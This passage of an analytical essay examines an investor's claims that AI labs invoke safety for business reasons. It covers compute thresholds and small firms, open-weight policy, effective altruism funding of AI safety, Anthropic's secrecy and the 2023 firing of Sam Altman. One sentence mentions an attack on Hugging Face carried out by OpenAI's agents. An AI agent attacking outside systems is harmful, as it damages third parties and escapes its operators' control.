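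Anthropic is the only leading laboratory that still clearly fits Harrison's description. It wants civil penalties for unsafe practices, and it wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. White notes that critics think its policies would help its business. They have a point about its requests for tighter chip export controls and for action against distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), because both would hold back Chinese competitors. Business interest is a harder explanation to support for a power to block dangerous releases, because it would apply first to the most capable models, some of which Anthropic makes.

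White, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), thinks the political fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. This view fits Harrison's idea that interests shape positions, but not his idea that incumbents form a bloc with a common aim. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI's president are funding opposite sides when both companies sell access to closed models and should gain from much the same rules.

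### What a threshold does to a small firm

Biden's order, SB 1047 and SB 53 all used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation above which a developer has legal duties. For SB 1047 to apply, training also had to cost more than $100 million, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Replit's code model of 2023 makes a good test, because Harrison and his co-authors cite it as evidence that small models can do well. It has 2.7 billion parameters. Replit's documentation gives 525 billion training tokens (fragments of text or code), made up of 175 billion tokens that the model saw three times. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. So the total is

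6 × (2.7 × 10⁹) × (525 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.5 × 10²¹

This is about one twelve-thousandth of the threshold. To reach it with a model of the same size, Replit would have needed some 6 quadrillion tokens. The same sum for three other open models gives:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Threshold is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's code model (2023) | 2.7 billion | 525 billion | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 12,000 times |
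| MosaicML's MPT-7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | 2,400 times |
| Meta's largest LLaMA (2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 180 times |
| Meta's largest Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 times |

Computing gets cheaper and legislators can lower a threshold, but none of these measures directly threatened a firm like Replit in 2023.

Harrison's best answer is that small firms seldom build their models from scratch. University researchers made the chatbot Vicuna for $300 by retraining LLaMA, which had cost Meta vastly more. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a law discourages Meta from publishing its next large model, thousands of small developers lose a model they could have modified, even though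 the law does not apply to them.

The commentary in AI Frontiers explains how that could happen. A company cannot monitor or withdraw a model once it has published the weights, so a law that makes developers liable for what strangers do with a modified model is far riskier for open developers than for closed ones. Exemptions for cheap models create a "regulatory cliff" just where open models become most useful. Llama 3.1 already exceeds the European Union's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

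This is a good argument against licensing and open-ended liability, but a much weaker one against reporting rules, which SB 53 more closely resembles. The same commentary accepts that the state could require outside evaluations and disclosure before a release.

Trade policy may be a bigger threat to small American firms. In July 2026 the White House accused China's Moonshot AI of building its open model Kimi K3 by distilling one of Anthropic's models, and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that a ban on open-weight models would give a few American companies "a legally protected moat". He is responding to Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who had written that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models. Stout does not quote Ball asking for a ban, and OpenAI signed the letter in favour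 of open weights. But an executive at an established company complaining about free competitors is close to what Harrison describes, even though Ball's complaint is about investment and not extinction.

### Meta's interests and Harrison's

In February 2025 Harrison used Meta as his example of a company whose interests made it open. By that August Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future models closed, citing "novel safety concerns". Munger's maxim can explain this, since a company that is open because openness serves its interests will stop when those interests change. Harrison's specific explanation fits less well, because Meta still had no cloud business to protect and still wanted better AI in Instagram. Presumably leading models had become more expensive to build and more valuable to keep from rivals. But if incentives explain both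 openness in February and secrecy in August, someone has to say beforehand which incentives will win, and Harrison does not do so.

Advocates of openness also have interests. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that they use the language of "democratization" to seek exemptions from rules that bind closed developers. Atkinson was a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models. He says that published weights are of little use to people without computing power, money, staff and expertise, and guesses that fewer than 100,000 people worldwide have the skills to use them fully.

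That guess is rough and leaves out indirect benefits. Few people can modify Linux, for example, but billions use phones that run on it. His legal point is stronger, because a developer that trains on pirated books has done the same thing whether or not it then publishes the model. He would exempt only non-commercial research by non-profit institutions, under strict conditions. Harrison and his co-authors also want AI to be "accessible to everyone", but they do not ask for open developers to be exempt from the law.

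Harrison's firm, Contrary, stood to gain from the openness he recommends. The joint report discloses that Contrary has stakes in Replit and in Nomic, the company of his co-authors Mulyar and Duderstadt. Harrison and his co-authors praise GPT4All, a model that runs on an ordinary processor with 4GB of memory, in three places, and they end by calling for models that run locally on low-powered machines. None of those passages mentions that Nomic makes GPT4All. In the November 2023 essay, Harrison names Replit among the companies behind the letter to Biden, with only a general disclaimer about Contrary's interests.

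Harrison's current biography at Contrary Research lists investments in Anduril, Ramp, Base Power, Valar Atomics and Cursor, but does not specify which stakes Contrary still holds. Cursor is the most relevant here because it built its coding tool largely on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and such a business does better when its suppliers have to compete.

These holdings do not make Harrison wrong. An investor who has them would probably favour open models whether or not they were safe, so his support is weak evidence that they are, and readers have to judge his arguments on their merits. He does not do the same for the laboratories, and treats their incentives as enough reason to call their warnings bluster.

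## Effective altruism's money, secrecy and role at OpenAI

Harrison thinks the incumbents talk about safety because it benefits their business. By contrast, he thinks effective altruists are sincere, but that their beliefs did harm by encouraging secrecy at Anthropic and leading OpenAI's board to fire a successful chief executive. Other critics, such as Weiss-Blatt, also argue that EA donors funded the spread of fear about AI extinction. Harrison cites her on other matters but does not make this argument himself.

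### Infohazards at Anthropic

In the joint report, Harrison and colleagues trace some of Anthropic's secrecy to the EA beliefs of some of its founders and largest backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second, which raised $580 million in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

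The joint report links EA to secrecy through the concept of an infohazard. Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The report's classic example is information that helps someone build a nuclear weapon, and its modern one is information that helps someone build a capable AI system. The report argues that if a company calls its trade secrets infohazards, its employees acquire a moral responsibility to keep them. Someone who would break a confidentiality agreement without much guilt may hesitate to endanger humanity.

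That is plausible, but it relies on a stricter definition than Bostrom's. The authors describe infohazards as ideas that people must keep secret, whereas Bostrom uses the term for a kind of risk and leaves open whether the benefits of publishing outweigh it. His catalogue includes a risk to intellectual property, where the only harm is that a firm loses its advantage over a rival. So a trade secret can be an infohazard in his sense without anyone having a moral duty to guard it. A company that presented guarding its trade secrets as a moral duty for this reason would deserve the authors' suspicion, but they give no example of Anthropic doing so.

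Ordinary commercial secrecy explains most of the facts in the joint report. Its main evidence is a ranking of AI developers by how well they complied with a draft of the European Union's AI law. Anthropic came second to last, largely because it disclosed so little about its training data, capabilities and evaluations. But the two companies that scored about as badly, Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs, are not known for any connection to EA. The joint report also contains a good comparison with Google, which didn't need a theory of infohazards to restrict publication. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led AI research there, introduced a policy of sharing papers only after Google had turned the work into products.

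Still, competition does not explain everything Anthropic did. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it generally does not publish research on capabilities, to avoid speeding up their progress, and that it had trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous. A company that cared only about market share would have kept its research secret but sold its chatbot as soon as it could. Harrison and his co-authors are probably right that belief explains part of Anthropic's behaviour, and their concession that it "likely has good intentions" fits this episode.

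The backers they name matter less than the founders. Amodei has said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board, so Bankman-Fried is unlikely to have shaped company policy. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to EA, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). In Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Amodei first bonded on a drive while discussing which charities could do the most good. The company prefers not to advertise the connection. Ozzie Gooen, a longtime participant in the movement, thinks this is wise, given what happened after Bankman-Fried made EA part of his brand. Gooen writes that Anthropic keeps about as much distance from EA "as they semi-honestly can".

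### Who pays for work on AI risk

In *2023*, Techdirt's review of that year, Weiss-Blatt calculated that EA organisations had given half a billion dollars since 2014 to what she calls the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The rest came from smaller funds, including one at FTX and one that Tallinn finances. She left out grants for nearer-term problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

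A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, she put the total at $1.6 billion. According to an endnote, this includes one gift of cryptocurrency, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, converted into $665 million. The gift accounts for most of the difference between her two totals, so the totals do not show that EA donors tripled their giving in a year.

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, cited her research when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) recounts in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

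Weiss-Blatt's first total now looks small. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed slightly more than in the whole of the previous year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who want to apply for grants, gives these figures for the largest funders:

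| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

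Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money appears in more than one row. The digest's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, presumably because the digest counts more kinds of grants. Including the smaller funders, the list totals about $1.8 billion for 2026, more than three times what Weiss-Blatt counted for 2014 to 2023. Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total.

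So Weiss-Blatt is right that a few rich donors, most of them with ties to EA, pay for much of the organised work on AI risk. She concludes that the movement is "top-down", not "grassroots". That may well be true of the organisations, but it doesn't follow that money produced the belief in AI risk. In 2000, twelve years before the Centre for Effective Altruism opened, Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that became MIRI. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2016.

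Weiss-Blatt herself supplies some of the best evidence on this point. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that EA's leaders cared most about existential risk from the start and used global poverty to attract recruits. She quotes William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, who wrote in 2012 that existential risk "dwarfed" poverty relief in importance, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2015 that supporters should be "kind of quiet" about AI risk in public. These quotations are embarrassing for a movement that prides itself on honesty. But if its leaders already held these views in 2012, the large grants that came later cannot have caused them.

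Some of the most prominent people who warn about AI did not come to the subject through EA. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) names Hinton and another neural network pioneer, Yoshua Bengio, among those warning about AI, and connects EA only to some of the technology elite who amplify their warnings. Bengio had been warning the public for two years before he accepted money from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn for LawZero, his safety research organisation.

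Sacks's claim about public opinion is even weaker. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If donors had spent a fortune teaching the public to fear extinction, more people would probably mention it.

Defenders of EA often say that the industry spends far more on the other side. That is obviously true of money for building AI, but much harder to establish for money spent on persuasion:

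- Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Both were records for the companies and far below what the big technology firms spend, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).
- An advocacy group put Big Tech's lobbying of Congress at $226,000 a day, Munis (2026) reports in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*. That would be about $82 million a year, and not all of it concerns AI.
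- Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. This leaves out the companies' own lobbyists.
- Leading the Future claimed a war chest of $125 million for the midterms and Meta's super PACs had $65 million, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

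Even with some double counting, these sums come to perhaps $400 million a year, well below what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. But the two sides spend their money on different things. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new research organisation. It also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Nobody appears to have compared the two sides' spending on politics alone.

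Industry money and EA money are also becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Pollard reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Just 1% of that would exceed everything Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined. Before the listing, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) had tied the field's next wave of funding to AI companies' stock market debuts.

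This gives critics a better argument than the one about the past decade. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. An investigator who relied on Anthropic's shareholders for similar funding would have a reason to be lenient with Anthropic. Harrison has not made this argument, although it follows naturally from his views on incentives.

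### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Over the next few days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft, and by Wednesday Altman had his job back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board: Sutskever, the think-tank researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

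Harrison wrote both of his accounts before most of this happened. For Contrary, he quoted the board's stated reason, described a cultural divide over safety and concluded that "the jury is out". In *The Leaders of Movements*, his essay for Investing 101, he compared the firing with Steve Jobs's removal at Apple in 1985. Apple's board pushed Jobs aside after disappointing Macintosh sales. Harrison wrote that Altman lost his job for "doing too good", with progress too good and fundraising too fast.

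Harrison blamed Sutskever, who wanted AI that "truly deeply loves humanity". He called EA and AI safety crusades, and thought Sutskever's devotion to them had led him to mistake OpenAI for the movement. "What Ilya Sutskever Really Wants", a September essay by Weiss-Blatt, was his source for Sutskever's frightening talk. Harrison wrote that EA had won a battle but not the war. He granted that e/acc is a crusade too, but clearly preferred it to EA.

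Later evidence weighs against Harrison's account of why the board removed Altman. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for two days that week, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and announced in March 2024 that the firm had found the cause to be a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development. WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him.

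In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had misinformed them about the company's safety processes. She also accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper he disliked.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 for *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. He confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year.

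None of these sources is neutral. Toner and Sutskever were defending their own decision, and OpenAI published the review's findings after Altman had won. But the two sides had opposite interests and still agreed that the dispute was about whether directors could trust Altman. Sutskever wrote his memo to persuade the board and might have left out some of his motives. His fears about AI may well have made him less patient with Altman, but that is a much weaker claim than the one in the newsletter.

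The people involved do not fit the two camps very well either. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner and McCauley had ties to EA but that it was unclear whether Sutskever belonged to the movement. Semafor counted three of the six board members as having deep ties to EA. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* responds to that claim. Sutskever also changed sides within three days, which would be unusual for someone firmly committed to a cause.

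Altman was hardly an accelerationist. He had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction six months before his firing, and two weeks before it Harrison had listed OpenAI among the companies whose alarm about AI served incumbents. Harrison used a rocket, presumably SpaceX's Starship, which flew the morning he wrote, as his symbol of e/acc's success. Musk, who owns SpaceX, had been a major funder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

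Harrison missed the strongest evidence for EA's influence on the board. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its then head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. Sutskever also testified that directors discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would fall apart without Altman, she answered that this could be consistent with its mission.

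OpenAI's 2018 charter already put the company's duty to humanity first and promised that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI. Toner's position must sound like fanaticism to an investor, but she was taking the charter literally, and she didn't need effective altruism to do so.

Several of Harrison's other judgments have held up. Sutskever agreed that the board was inexperienced and had rushed. Harrison was also reasonably surprised that Microsoft and other investors, who had put in billions, got no warning of the firing. The divide over safety that he described for Contrary was real, even if it did not cause the firing. Sutskever left in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". EA did lose the larger fight over OpenAI, within five days of its initial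 win.

### What EA's defenders reply

Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered the movement's critics later that month in "In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism". He complained that people spoke as if EA had done only two things, endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle the firing of Altman. He pointed instead to the movement's charitable work, which he estimated had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly in poor countries.

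Alexander returned to OpenAI in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024). After FTX, people had told effective altruists to call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without conclusive proof, to value strong boards, and to stay quiet in a scandal until a lawyer said otherwise. OpenAI's board did roughly all of this a year later, and it went badly. Alexander argues that a movement should not rebuild itself around its latest disaster. His essay also suggests a simpler account of the firing than Harrison's, in which the directors thought they had caught an executive misleading them, and they handled it clumsily.

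One commenter in an EA Forum discussion, *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, was less forgiving, calling the board's silence a disaster for EA's reputation and blaming it on "staggering incompetency". Gooen has heard several reports of employers in AI policy rejecting applicants because of their history in EA. He also describes a looser movement than Harrison's word "crusade" implies. He writes that Open Philanthropy funds most EA activity but tries not to take responsibility for it and treats the relationship as a series of transactions.

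Alexander's figure for lives saved does not settle whether EA has done more good than harm, even for people who admire the movement. When Pablo (2023) shared *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* on the EA Forum, the forecaster Eli Lifland replied that most of EA's leading members probably consider long-term and catastrophic risks more important than global health. By those members' standards, the answer depends largely on EA's effect on AI.

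The psychologist Steven Pinker has used the same kind of arithmetic against the movement. According to Techdirt, he said the half-billion dollars that Weiss-Blatt counted could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, or one for every $5,000. At that rate, the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026 could save 200,000 people, as many as Alexander credited the whole movement with saving. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the AI spending would save more people than that only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 41,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, and judging whether the money achieves it requires first estimating how likely AI is to kill everyone.
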